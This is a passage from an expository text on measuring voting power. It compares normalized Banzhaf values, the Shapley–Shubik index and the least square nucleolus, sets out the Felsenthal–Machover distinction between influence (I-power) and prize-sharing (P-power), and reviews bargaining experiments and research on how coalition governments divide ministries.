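With three players, additive normalization always gives the Shapley value, so the shares in [3; 2, 1, 1] are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro, in *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value*, credit both this normalization and the proportional one to a 1992 paper by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman.

Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo found a separate justification for the additive version in 1996. For any division of the surplus, a coalition's *excess* is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive, so a positive excess is a reason to complain. Among all divisions that hand out exactly v(N), the additive normalization makes the excesses as equal as possible, in the sense that it minimizes their variance. They called this division the least square prenucleolus.

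The average excess is the same for every division of the same surplus, so in our example we only need to compare the sums of the squared excesses. At 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, the excess is −2/3 for A alone, 1/6 each for AB and AC, −1/6 each for B and C alone, and −1/3 for BC. The squares add up to 0.667. The sum is 0.68 for the proportional shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and 1 for the core division, which gives A everything. The core division has the largest sum because the criterion penalizes giving a coalition more than it could earn as heavily as giving it less. No coalition gets less than it could earn under the core division, but A gets the whole surplus and could earn nothing alone.

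Additive normalization satisfies additivity, so partners receive the same total shares whether they keep one account or two. By Shapley's theorem, it must therefore violate one of his other axioms, and with four or more players it can violate the null player axiom. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Additive normalization divides the remaining 1/4 equally among all four players, so the three voters get 5/16 each and the fourth player, who has no vote, gets 1/16.

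If the Banzhaf values sum to more than the prize, subtracting the excess equally from all players makes a null player pay. Under [2; 1, 1, 1, 0], any two of the first three players win, so those three have values of 1/2 each and the total exceeds the prize of 1 by 1/2. Taking 1/8 from each of the four players leaves the first three with 3/8 each and the fourth, a null player, with −1/8. With a fund of 100, the fourth player would owe the others 12.50.

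Ruiz and colleagues ruled out such negative shares by requiring that nobody get less than they can earn alone. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues showed that the resulting rule, the *least square nucleolus*, has a simple formula in terms of Banzhaf values. Everyone gives up the same amount, except that a player who reaches zero gives up no more and the others split the rest equally. In [2; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first three voters give up 1/6 each and the fourth gives up nothing, so the first three get 1/3 each and the fourth gets 0.

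Exempting one player from a negative payment can reduce another player's payment to 0. In a five-player game from the 1996 paper with a surplus of 2, the Banzhaf values are 0.0375, 0.0875, 0.80625, 0.80625 and 0.6625, which add up to 2.4. Subtracting 0.08 from each value to remove the excess leaves the first player with -0.0425 and the second with 0.0075. If the first player is exempted and the other four split the 0.0425 equally, each loses about 0.0106. This is more than the second player has left, so the first and second players both get 0.

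This correction applies only to debts, so it does not stop payments to null players when the Banzhaf total is too low. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] the fourth person still receives 1/16. Adding more people without a vote leaves the three voters' total at 3/4, but the missing quarter is then divided among more people. If a project worth 100 had three indispensable partners and 97 bystanders, each partner would get 25.25 and the bystanders would get 24.25 between them.

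## Power as influence and power as a share of a prize

Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to the surplus makes sense only if the members of a voting body have something to share. Theorists disagree about whether a vote gives them anything to share.

Shapley wrote in 1962 that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff". On this view, the coalition that carries a motion wins control of the body, and a member's power is the share of that control they can expect to get. The members' shares must then add up to 1 under every voting rule. In 1954 Shapley and Shubik had claimed that any scheme for dividing power in a committee "either yields the power index defined above or leads to logical inconsistency". Felsenthal and Machover point out that this is false. Shapley's proof that only his value satisfies his axioms covers all surplus games, and it fails for voting rules because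 the sum of two voting rules is not a voting rule. Pradeep Dubey gave a valid proof in 1975, but it assumes the transfer property, which Felsenthal and Machover don't think a measure of voting power has to satisfy.

Coleman argued that most votes produce no payoff to divide, because the people who pass a bill cannot split its consequences among themselves. If A and B vote to move the head office, for example, neither can give the other a share of the move. Power in such a vote is control over whether the body acts. Coleman allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention that nominates a candidate. The winning candidate has spoils to distribute among the delegations that gave their support, so it makes sense to estimate a delegation's share.

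### I-power and P-power

In *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power* (1998), Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker named the two kinds of power that Coleman had distinguished. I-power is a voter's potential influence over whether proposals pass. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side.

Felsenthal and Machover trace the difference to what each notion treats as the outcome of a vote. For I-power, the outcome is whether the bill passes, while for P-power it is how the prize is distributed, and passing the bill is only a step towards that. I-power therefore assumes voters who care about policy and vote on the merits of the bill, whatever the rule and whatever they expect the others to do. P-power assumes voters who want part of the prize. They need to be on the winning side, so they bargain before voting, and the voting rule affects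 how they vote because it affects how well they can bargain.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that influence is not a share of anything, partly because the outcome of a vote is usually a public good or a public harm. A UN Security Council resolution, for example, also affects the states that voted against it and states with no seat, and the gains and losses need not add up to a fixed total. Shapley, by contrast, had used the Council as an example of a body where power is the payoff.

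Secret ballots are another difficulty for P-power. Winners can share a prize only if they know who voted with them, and a deal made before the vote cannot be enforced if nobody can check how members voted. Members of a body that votes in secret still influence its decisions, so their voting power cannot be a share of a prize that they have no way to claim.

P-power also has no absolute amount. The members' shares are the same under simple majority and under unanimity, but their Banzhaf measures differ. The voting rule does not determine the size of the prize, so we cannot tell from the rule whether the members have together become more or less powerful.

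Some usable voting rules let two opposed groups both win. Under Coleman's fire-alarm rule, any one of seven members can raise the alarm. This is clear as a voting rule, but if the same seven people had a fund of 100 and any one of them could claim all of it, their claims could total 700. The Shapley–Shubik formula still gives each member 1/7, but it is hard to say what game they are playing. Machover argues that theorists have a reason to exclude such rules only if they are thinking of P-power, or power as a share of a prize.

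Felsenthal and Machover also object that cooperative game theory leaves no room for abstention. The usual model of the Security Council is wrong, for example, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. But this objection doesn't favour either notion of power, because the ordinary Banzhaf measure also allows only two options, and the mathematician Edward Bolger extended both indices to votes with more.

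The secret-ballot and fire-alarm arguments show that P-power cannot be a general account of voting power. It may still be a good account of power in an open vote over a divisible prize, the case Coleman had already set aside.

### A weaker bloc whose members all gain

Treating influence as a share also leads to mistakes about alliances. In 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticized the use of power indices for the EU. The normalized Banzhaf indices of four Mediterranean governments in the Council of Ministers added up to 0.322, but a bloc of the four would have had an index of only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why these governments would ever vote as a bloc if doing so reduced their power.

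Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that this would be a good question about shares of a prize. But the normalized index had fallen partly because the bloc would also have given other governments more influence. The four governments' unscaled measures added up to 0.325, and the bloc's was 0.355. Felsenthal and Machover warned against reading much into the 0.325, because it adds the probabilities of events that can happen together.

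The old Council of Ministers shows how misleading it can be to add up members' Banzhaf measures. Under the rule of 1958, [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], France and Germany each had a measure of 5/16 and Belgium had 3/16, for a sum of 13/16. If the three always voted together, their bloc would have ten votes. It would be decisive whenever the other three countries supplied at least two yes votes, which happens in six of the eight ways those countries can vote. The bloc's measure would therefore be 12/16, an apparent loss of 1/16.

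But suppose they settle the bloc's vote by simple majority among themselves. Each is then decisive inside the bloc half the time, and the bloc is decisive in the Council three quarters of the time, so each has a measure of 1/2 × 3/4 = 6/16. All three have gained, which could not happen with money, since three people who pool 13 coins and end up with 12 to share cannot all be richer. Felsenthal and Machover proved in 2002 that forming a bloc can benefit its members even when its measure is smaller than the sum of their separate measures, and can harm them even when it is larger.

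### Swings read as payoffs

Laver thought that parties able to destroy the same coalition should share its profits. He mistakenly believed that Ron Johnston had invented the Banzhaf index, and he preferred the Shapley–Shubik index because he believed it described a real process of bargaining. Shapley and Shubik had not claimed this. They called the orders in which voters join a coalition "just a convenient conceptual device".

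Johnston replied, rather vaguely, that he and Laver were discussing different kinds of power, but he still changed the calculation to suit Laver. Felsenthal and Machover think the change spoiled a good index of influence, because the correction makes sense only when power means a share of a prize.

Barry's objection was more exact. He wrote in 1980 that the Banzhaf index in effect weights a coalition by the number of members who could bring it down. This is correct if the normalized index is read as a division of a prize. In [3; 2, 1, 1], suppose that one winning coalition forms and that its critical members, those it cannot win without, split the prize equally. AB and AC each have two critical members, and ABC has only A. The expected shares equal the normalized values of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 only if AB and AC each form with probability 2/5 and ABC with probability 1/5. Barry thought the opposite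 weighting more plausible, since a coalition that many people can wreck should be less likely to form.

The unscaled measure makes no such assumption. It treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, and it counts AB for both A and B because either of them could have changed the result. Barry therefore had a good argument against dividing money by the normalized index, but he wrongly applied it to measuring influence by swings.

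### From 1995 to 1998

Felsenthal and Machover had made a similar mistake themselves in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* (1995), where they proposed conditions that any reasonable index of relative voting power should meet. The normalized Banzhaf index failed one of these conditions, because a voter's index can fall when the voter annexes another voter's vote. Felsenthal and Machover rejected it and concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index, which had passed every test they then thought genuine, was the only reasonable choice.

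By 1998 Felsenthal and Machover had changed their minds, since annexation can lower a voter's share of the total influence but never the voter's own chance of being decisive. That year, in their paper with Zwicker, they also found a serious fault in the Shapley–Shubik index. Machover later counted himself and Felsenthal "among the sinners" who had confused power as influence with power as a share of a prize.

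Machover argues that a measure has to start from a coherent informal idea, and that we should then check whether its mathematical behaviour suits that idea. This is his answer to a possible suspicion that the distinction only serves to save a favourite index, since its defenders can assign any condition it fails to the other notion of power. The Banzhaf measure meets his demand because it was a probability with a plain meaning before anyone tested it against postulates. The normalized index has no comparable meaning as a share of a prize.

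### Two derivations for each index

Straffin's model complicates the pairing of the Banzhaf measure with influence and the Shapley–Shubik index with prizes. In the model, voters share a common probability of voting yes, and the Shapley–Shubik index is a voter's chance of being decisive, with no prize or bargaining. Machover accepts that the model concerns I-power (power as influence) and that it works for secret ballots. He objects that it is no longer a priori, because it assumes that voters behave like clones of one another.

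Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, argue against sorting the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices into two kinds. Each index is both an average of marginal contributions in a surplus game and a probability of being decisive, as a pivot for Shapley–Shubik and as a voter with a swing for Banzhaf. If the Shapley–Shubik index measures P-power because it came from game theory, then the Banzhaf index can measure P-power too. Freixas and Pons (2019) lend support to this view by deriving six well-known indices from a single probabilistic method.

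Turnovec and colleagues are right that an index's origin doesn't determine what it measures, but this doesn't mean there is only one thing to measure. A's index of 2/3 can be the chance that A is decisive when B and C share an unknown inclination, or it can be A's expected share of a fund. These interpretations answer different questions, and we would need different evidence to check each one.

On one view, a committee's total power is constant, because its authority to choose between a motion and the status quo is the same under every quota, and its members can only have shares of that power. *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) characterizes the two indices by lists of axioms that differ in a single item. For the Shapley–Shubik index, that item is the condition that total losses of power equal total gains, which is natural if a committee's power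 is constant. But even when the committee's authority is constant, the number of members who could have changed the decision can vary, and it is on average much higher under simple majority than under unanimity.

### Committees that vote and committees that bargain

Laruelle and Valenciano prefer to distinguish committees that can only accept or reject a finished proposal from committees that can bargain. In *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* (2005), they describe the first kind by its voting rule and the probability of each pattern of votes. They then calculate each member's chance of being decisive and chance of getting the desired result. If all patterns are equally likely, the chance of being decisive is the Banzhaf measure. If instead every number of yes votes is equally likely, and all sets of yes-voters of the same size are equally likely, it is the Shapley–Shubik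 index.

In the second kind of committee, members seek one of many possible agreements, and any winning coalition can enforce the agreement it chooses. Laruelle and Valenciano extended John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining to this case. Nash's solution for two people is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what they would have without a deal. In a weighted version, each gain is raised to an exponent that acts as that person's bargaining weight. Laruelle and Valenciano proved that axioms like Nash's lead to a weighted solution for a committee, with weights that depend on the voting rule.

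These axioms allow any weights that add up to 1, treat players in the same position alike and give null players nothing, so the normalized Banzhaf index qualifies. If we add a version of the transfer property, only the Shapley–Shubik index remains. When members bargain over a sum of money, the weights are also their shares, so under the Shapley–Shubik index A, B and C would get 66⅔, 16⅔ and 16⅔ from the fund of 100.

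Bargaining is a better foundation for the Shapley–Shubik index than the order in which members join a coalition, because it begins with people who have something to bargain over. It also avoids having to classify each index once and for all. Three shareholders with 2, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 3 can use their power as influence when they decide whether to move the office, and as a claim to a share of a prize when they divide a fund. The weak point is still the transfer property, since a member who sees no reason to accept it for influence may see none for bargaining either.

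### The bicameral paradox

Felsenthal and Machover came to doubt whether P-power has any sound measure, partly because they and Zwicker had found that the Shapley–Shubik index violates their bicameral postulate. When a bill needs the approval of two separate chambers, this postulate requires the ratios between the members' power within one chamber to be the same as when that chamber decides alone.

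A president with a veto can be treated as a second chamber with one member. Under [3; 2, 1, 1] alone, the Shapley–Shubik indices of A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so A has four times as much as B. Adding the president changes them to 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12 and gives the president 5/12, so A now has five times as much as B. The Banzhaf measures of A, B and C halve from 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 to 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so A still has three times as much as B.

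Adding a second chamber can even reverse the Shapley–Shubik ranking of two members of the first. In one example, the first chamber has six members, D to I. D can carry a motion with F and G, or with H and I, while E needs only F, and any coalition that contains one of these winning groups also wins. The second chamber has two members, who must both agree.

| | First chamber alone, Shapley–Shubik | With second chamber, Shapley–Shubik | First chamber alone, Banzhaf | With second chamber, Banzhaf |
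|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.183 | 0.073 | 0.281 | 0.070 |
| E | 0.217 | 0.065 | 0.344 | 0.086 |

Laruelle and Valenciano show why this happens. If the chambers vote independently, a member's chance of being decisive is the chance of being decisive in their own chamber times the chance that the other chamber approves. The second factor is the same for all members of a chamber, so it cannot change their ranking. Under the coin-toss model it is 1/4 here, so both Banzhaf measures shrink to a quarter of their size.

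Reading the Shapley–Shubik index as a chance of being decisive assumes that all the voters share one unknown probability of saying yes. Approval by the second chamber is a sign that this probability is high. D needs two partners and does best when support is high, so D overtakes E. Laruelle and Valenciano conclude that this is not paradoxical. Opinions in the two chambers are usually correlated, and when they are, a member's influence should depend on both.

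They argue that a newcomer with a veto cannot help one old member more than another. This is convincing for influence in a body whose members vote independently, since one more required consent reduces each old member's chance of being decisive by the same factor. It is less convincing for the division of a prize such as a fund, which was Felsenthal and Machover's concern. A and the president can each block any deal, while B and C can still replace each other, so there is no obvious reason why the president's share should reduce the other three shares by the same proportion.

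### Six postulates for a share of the prize

Felsenthal (2016), in *A well-behaved index of a priori P-power for simple n-person games*, went back to the method of 1995, this time for prizes alone. He listed six postulates for an index whose shares add up to 1:

- A null player gets 0, a dictator gets 1, and a veto player gets at least as much as a player without a veto.
- A voter with more votes than another gets at least as much.
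- If one voter gives votes to another, the recipient's share does not fall.
- A voter who annexes all of another's votes does not lose by it.
- A veto player gets at least 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest winning coalition.
- When a new member with a veto joins, the ratios between the old members' shares stay the same.

Felsenthal tested seven existing indices, and each violated at least one postulate. The Shapley–Shubik index fails the last postulate, as the president's veto showed. The normalized Banzhaf index fails the annexation postulate and the postulate about the smallest winning coalition. Suppose a motion needs A's consent together with either X or at least four of seven other members. A and X can win as a pair, so by the latter postulate A should get at least half. The Banzhaf measure is 3/4 for A, 1/4 for X and 5/64 for each of the seven others. These add up to 99/64, so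 A's normalized share is 48/99, or 48.5%.

Felsenthal proposed an index that meets all six postulates. It counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, treats them as equally likely, and splits the prize equally within each. In [3; 2, 1, 1] these coalitions are AB and AC, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They are also AB and AC in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], so the fourth voter, D, gets nothing, although B and C need D's vote to win without A. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* adapts the index to players with existing alliances. However, it is hard to see why anyone should expect only the smallest coalitions to form.

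The six postulates do not single out this index either, because another rule also meets all of them. That rule gives each veto player 1/k and divides the rest equally among the other non-null players. If nobody has a veto, all non-null players get the same share, so in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] the voter with one vote gets as much as the voter with three.

We cannot narrow the choice by adding the transfer property either. Among indices whose shares add up to 1, which treat players in the same position alike and give null players nothing, only the Shapley–Shubik index has that property, and it fails the last postulate. A measure of P-power therefore cannot have both the transfer property and the fixed ratios. In 2003, well before Felsenthal proposed his own index, he and Machover called the Shapley–Shubik index the best candidate, if the notion of P-power was coherent at all.

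### Disputes about influence

There is more agreement about how to measure influence, but the Banzhaf measure has critics there too. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, agree that the postulate about the smallest winning coalition applies to power as a share of a prize. An outsider who wants a bill to pass would try to buy the cheapest winning coalition, and every winning coalition includes any veto player, so the postulate describes what a vote is worth to a buyer.

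They then restate it in terms of influence. If three members are all indispensable, and together they can decide everything, each should have at least a third of a dictator's power. The Banzhaf measure gives each of them 1/4, because each is decisive only when the other two both vote yes, which happens one time in four. But dividing a dictator's power by three treats power as a quantity to be divided among people, which advocates of I-power deny.

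Abizadeh and Vetta have a stronger point about partial influence. When A, B and C all vote yes under [3; 2, 1, 1], B isn't decisive, because A and C would have won without B, but B still contributed to the result. Their *Recursive Measure* gives B half a point for this vote. It considers the two winning coalitions that can remain when one voter switches to no, and averages B's scores in them. B scores 1 in AB, where it is decisive, and 0 in AC, where it is on the losing side. If all patterns of votes are equally likely, A's overall score is 5/6 and B's is 17/48, or about 0.35. Whether B deserves the half point depends on whether influence means only being able to change the result or also helping to bring it about.

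Laruelle and Valenciano give an example in which the chance of being decisive seems to miss some of a voter's control over the result. Three voters decide by simple majority. With probability 9/16, the first and third vote yes and the second votes no. Each of the other seven patterns has probability 1/16. The first voter wins seven times in eight and is decisive three quarters of the time. If the second voter starts copying the first, the first always wins but is decisive only a quarter of the time. This is because the calculation changes only the first voter's vote and leaves the copied vote as it was, so it does not include the control the first voter has through the follower's vote.

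### Verbal and real disagreements

Much of the argument between Turnovec and his colleagues and Felsenthal and Machover over which kind of power an index "really" measures is about the word "power". In [3; 2, 1, 1], A has a 3/4 chance of being decisive when B and C vote by tossing coins, and a 2/3 chance when they share an unknown probability of voting yes. A also has a bargaining weight of 2/3 if we accept Laruelle and Valenciano's axioms and the transfer property. Nobody disputes these calculations, and whether only the first should be called voting power is a question about what to call it.

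Laver and Barry's disagreement with the index's defenders was also partly about words. They were right that swings are not payoffs, but Banzhaf never said they were. Confusing the two became a practical error when people compared normalized indices across voting rules and wrongly told voters that they had lost influence.

Whether a vote gives the winners a prize they can keep from the losers is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between items on the same agenda. Whether the members vote independently is also a question of fact, and it determines how well coin tosses describe their influence. The disagreement over whether to choose the transfer property or fixed ratios is also substantive, because people who choose differently will divide the same fund differently.

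## How winnings are divided in experiments and governments

People who bargain over a prize might end up with shares close to the normalized Banzhaf index, although the Banzhaf value was not designed to divide one. The index would then be a useful forecast, even if it is a poor rule for sharing. Laboratory experiments can test this directly because the experimenters set the votes, the quota and the sum of money. Coalition governments offer a second test because their parties have to divide the ministries.

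### Dividing 120 points

In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) had 160 students at the University of Nottingham divide 120 points in weighted voting games. Some played [5; 3, 2, 2], which has the same winning coalitions as [3; 2, 1, 1] and gives the voter with three votes a veto. Others played [4; 3, 2, 2], where any two voters can win, or [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], which adds a fourth voter to the first game. Each student played ten rounds, with new partners and randomly reassigned votes each time. Any voter could propose a division on screen or replace it at any moment, and the first division to collect enough votes took effect.

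Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, ran the same three games with 160 students under a stricter procedure. Every voter wrote a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the group started again, up to 20 times. This procedure comes from the leading model of bargaining in legislatures, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. The table gives the points per voter, averaged for the two experiments over all ten rounds and then over the last four.

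| Game and voter | Normalized Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Baron–Ferejohn model | Free bargaining | Structured bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2], three votes | 72 | 80 | 118 | 80.6, 91.1 | 69.5, 78.7 |
| two votes | 24 | 20 | 1 | 19.7, 14.4 | 25.2, 20.6 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2], three votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46.2, 47.2 | 41.4, 40.8 |
| two votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36.9, 36.4 | 38.9, 39.6 |
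| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], three votes | 50 | 50 | 44.8 | 59.7, 68.9 | 52.8, 51.0 |
| two votes | 30 | 30 | 30.4 | 27.3, 25.1 | 29.8, 30.6 |
| one vote | 10 | 10 | 14.5 | 5.6, 0.9 | 7.6, 7.7 |

The two indices differ only in the game with a veto player. In free bargaining the veto player averaged 80.6 points, almost exactly the Shapley–Shubik figure, but their share rose over the rounds. About a third of groups split the points equally among everybody in the first round, and only 2 of 48 did in the last. When the veto player made a deal with just one other voter, their share rose from 77 points in the first round to 98 in the last. Over the last four rounds, the veto player's overall average was above both indices.

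Under the structured procedure, the veto player's average started nearer the Banzhaf figure and ended nearer the Shapley–Shubik one. So which index appears to fit better depends on the procedure and on how much practice the players have had. Both indices depend only on which coalitions win, so each gives a single figure, while the four averages range from 70 to 91.

The indices do better at predicting the direction of change when a voter joins. In 1976 Steven Brams and Paul Affuso pointed out that an old member's index can rise when a body admits a new member, and called this the paradox of new members. Adding the fourth voter to [5; 3, 2, 2] removes the veto, and the normalized Banzhaf index of each voter with two votes rises from 24 points to 30. Adding the same voter to [4; 3, 2, 2] and raising the quota to five raises the strongest voter's index from 40 to 50. Both gains appeared in both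 experiments. A forecast based on shares of the votes would have got the direction wrong, because every old member's share falls.

The second gain is surprising because the strongest voter and the newcomer cannot win as a pair and never need each other's votes. Under the structured procedure, the strongest voter gained mainly by joining winning coalitions more often. The newcomer also limited what the strongest voter could demand. In free bargaining, the two middle voters and the newcomer shut out the strongest voter in only 8 of 160 groups, but the strongest voter took about 69 points from a typical two-person deal, compared with 98 for the veto player in the first game.

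Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009), in *Power and preferences*, confirmed the basic findings with new data and found that even small changes in how much players liked particular partners shifted the shares significantly. An index calculated from the voting rule alone does not account for these preferences.

### A price for each vote

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, a voter supports a proposal that gives them at least what they expect to get if it fails. The proposer forms a winning coalition with the partners who require the smallest total share, gives each of them that minimum, and keeps the rest.

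We can work out how many points each voter should expect in the veto game by starting from the last round. The last proposer can take everything, so each voter expects 40 points before anyone knows who will propose. One round earlier, a proposer offers 40 to one partner and keeps 80. The veto player proposes a third of the time and must be the partner otherwise, and so expects 80/3 + (2/3) × 40 = 53⅓. Each of the others also proposes a third of the time, but is a partner only when the veto player proposes and chooses them, so each expects 80/3 + 40/6 = 33⅓. The gap widens with each earlier round, until the veto player expects 118 points and the others 1 each. In experiments, players with little power turned down small offers, and the veto player never came close to 118.

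In 2005 James Snyder, Michael Ting and Stephen Ansolabehere extended the model to voters with unequal votes. According to Kamm and Siegenthaler's *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* (2022), they found that in some games expected payoffs are proportional to votes if the parties' chances of proposing are too.

In a parliament with parties of 3, 2, 1 and 1 seats, four seats make a majority. The largest party can win with any other, and the three smaller ones can win together. The smallest whole-number weights that give the same winning coalitions are [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], so the parties propose with probabilities 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. A smaller party can win either with the largest party or with the two other smaller ones. If the largest party required a larger share for its vote than those two together, no smaller party would choose it, and the share it required would fall. If it required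 a smaller share, every smaller party would choose it, and the share it required would rise. The largest party therefore ends up requiring twice as much as a smaller party, and the expected shares are 2/5 for the largest party and 1/5 for each of the others.

Both power indices give the largest party 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, a ratio of three to one. The largest party is a swing in six of the eight combinations of the other parties, and each smaller party is a swing in two. The indices count every combination, but a proposer needs only the one that will accept the smallest total share. A partner's share therefore follows its weight, as long as the proposer can replace a partner who demands too much. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the largest party has a veto and cannot be replaced, so the weights do not predict the model's payoffs.

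Drouvelis and colleagues also give the model's payoffs for the Council of Ministers of 1958, with every country equally likely to propose. France, with four votes, gets 23.8%, and Belgium, with two, gets 11.9%. Their normalized Banzhaf indices are 23.8% and 14.3%. Luxembourg is a null player, so its vote never matters, but it still gets 4.8% because it proposes one time in six. When it proposes, it gives 71.4% to the three large countries and keeps 28.6%.

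The model overstates the proposer's advantage. In [4; 3, 2, 2], it predicts that a proposer will keep 80 points and give a partner 40. In the structured experiment, proposers who dealt with only one partner kept between 61 and 67 on average.

### Votes that confer no power

A party often has more seats than another without having more ways to win. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson argued that coalition partners divide their winnings in proportion to the votes they bring, and that whoever builds a coalition chooses the winning coalition with the fewest votes. If three parties have 2, 2 and 1 votes and three votes win, his theory predicts that a party with two votes will join the party with one and take two thirds of the money. The Banzhaf measure, the Shapley–Shubik index and the Baron–Ferejohn model instead treat the three parties as equals.

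Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli tested this in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (2004) by having subjects take turns demanding part of $50 until some majority's demands fitted within it. The 33 inexperienced subjects formed mostly two-person coalitions, in which those with one vote got 51% on average. Among 15 experienced subjects, those with one vote got 49%. Gamson's rule gives them 33%.

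Concern for fairness may have moved the results away from Gamson's prediction here, since a subject with two votes kept the whole share as one person. In another treatment of the same size, subjects with two votes took home only half of what they won, as if they had to share it with a colleague. Subjects with one vote got 42% in that treatment, and their share rose to 46% with experience.

In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, subjects with 45, 45 and 9 votes divided $30 under Baron–Ferejohn rules. When proposers with 45 votes formed a two-person coalition with the subject who had nine, they gave that subject 39% on average, and 42% once subjects had experience. Gamson's rule gives 17%.

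In *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) compared two five-player voting games in which all players have equal power. Some groups played [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and others played [18; 9, 8, 7, 6, 5], where any three players also win. Early on, the players with more votes had an advantage, but it shrank or disappeared with experience. It disappeared faster when the players had a break.

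Not every experiment has had this result. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, also by Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, cites one by Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton in which shares were proportional to votes or closer to equal. On the whole, though, players with a little practice bargain according to their opportunities to form coalitions more than their number of votes. This supports every theory based on winning coalitions, but it doesn't favour the Banzhaf measure over the others, because they all predict equal shares in these games.

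### Ministries

In cabinets, by contrast, political scientists have repeatedly found that a party's share of the ministries is close to its share of the government's seats, a pattern they call Gamson's law. Under this law, a government of parties with 100 and 50 seats would give two thirds of the posts to the first and one third to the second. Kamm and Siegenthaler quote a 1973 study by Eric Browne and Mark Franklin in which seats explained ministries "almost on a one-to-one basis".

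To compare the division of ministries with a power index, we must consider only the parties in government, because the normalized Banzhaf index also gives shares to opposition parties, which get no ministries.

Ansolabehere, Snyder, Aaron Strauss and Ting challenged the law in 2005. They replaced seats with voting weights, the smallest whole numbers that give the same winning coalitions, because the number of seats plays no role in their theory. Among parties that joined a government another party formed, the share of posts rose in line with the weight. The formateur, the party that forms the government, also received a substantial bonus, as the Baron–Ferejohn model implies.

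Paul Warwick and James Druckman objected to leaving out a variable that predicts the data as well as seats do. In 2006 they put seat shares and voting weights into the same regressions for 14 West European countries. The coefficients were 0.63 to 0.71 for seat shares and 0.14 to 0.26 for voting weights. By these estimates, seats matter much more than opportunities to form coalitions.

Fréchette and colleagues used their laboratory data to show that regressions of this kind can mislead. Gamson's law implies a slope of 1 on seat share and a constant of 0, while equal division between two partners implies a slope of 0 and a constant of 0.5. The usual regression gave a slope of 0.58 and a constant of 0.18, closer to Gamson's law than to equal division, even though the laboratory partners had split the money almost equally. When they counted a partner's seats only if that partner belonged to the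 cheapest coalition, as Gamson's theory requires, the slope fell to 0.16 and the constant rose to 0.39. The usual regression also fits coalitions of all three parties too easily, because their seat shares always add up to 1.

Kamm and Siegenthaler offer another explanation, which depends on when parties commit to a coalition. They had 432 students at the University of Valencia divide 100 points in parliaments with 1, 2 and 2 votes or 1, 1, 2 and 3 votes. Each vote represented one student, and one representative bargained for each party and shared the winnings equally with its members. In some sessions, representatives could agree only on a complete division. In others, they could first commit to a coalition and then settle the shares.

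When the parties in the experiment could agree only on a complete division, seat shares accounted for 37% of a party's bargaining power, and its opportunities to form coalitions accounted for a little over half. When they could commit to a coalition first, they did so in 88% of the negotiations, and seat shares then accounted for 69% and coalition opportunities for 19%. These last two figures are close to Warwick and Druckman's coefficients for real governments. Once a coalition is fixed, a party can no longer threaten to leave for a better partner, so dividing the winnings in proportion to seats becomes the obvious settlement. If real parties also choose their partners before they divide the posts, an index based on alternative coalitions measures options they have already given up.

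Seat shares in that experiment can also happen to match the ratio of the parties' swings. When the party with three seats joins a party with one, Gamson's law divides the points 75 to 25, and so do their swings, six to two. With a two-seat partner, the law gives 60 to 40, while the swings still give 75 to 25. When representatives had first committed to a coalition, the division of points stayed close to Gamson's law with either partner.

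### The 30 points that nobody received

So far the comparison has used Banzhaf values rescaled to add up to the prize, so a good fit would show only that their proportions are right and would not test their total. In [5; 3, 2, 2], the rules required every proposal to divide exactly 120 points. The unscaled values are 90, 30 and 30, which add up to 150. In the last four rounds of free bargaining, the veto player got 91.1 points, close to its unscaled value, but the other two got 14.4 each instead of 30. Adding the fourth voter raises the unscaled total to 180, though the groups still had only 120 points to divide.

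The unscaled values can be read as a forecast of how two voters divide the prize when they can win together and the others cannot win without them. The pair's values then add up to the whole prize, because by 2-efficiency their sum equals the value of the merged pair, which would be a dictator. In [4; 3, 2, 2] the forecast is 60 points each, and four fifths of the smallest winning coalitions in free bargaining split the points that way. In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] the forecast gives the strongest voter 75 points from a deal with one middle voter, and the actual average was about 69.

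A party's Banzhaf value can't be read as its share of the ministries when a coalition needs three members. In the parliament with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, each of the three smaller parties has a value of 1/4. If they formed a government together, their values would add up to only three quarters of the ministries.

### Games that separate the indices

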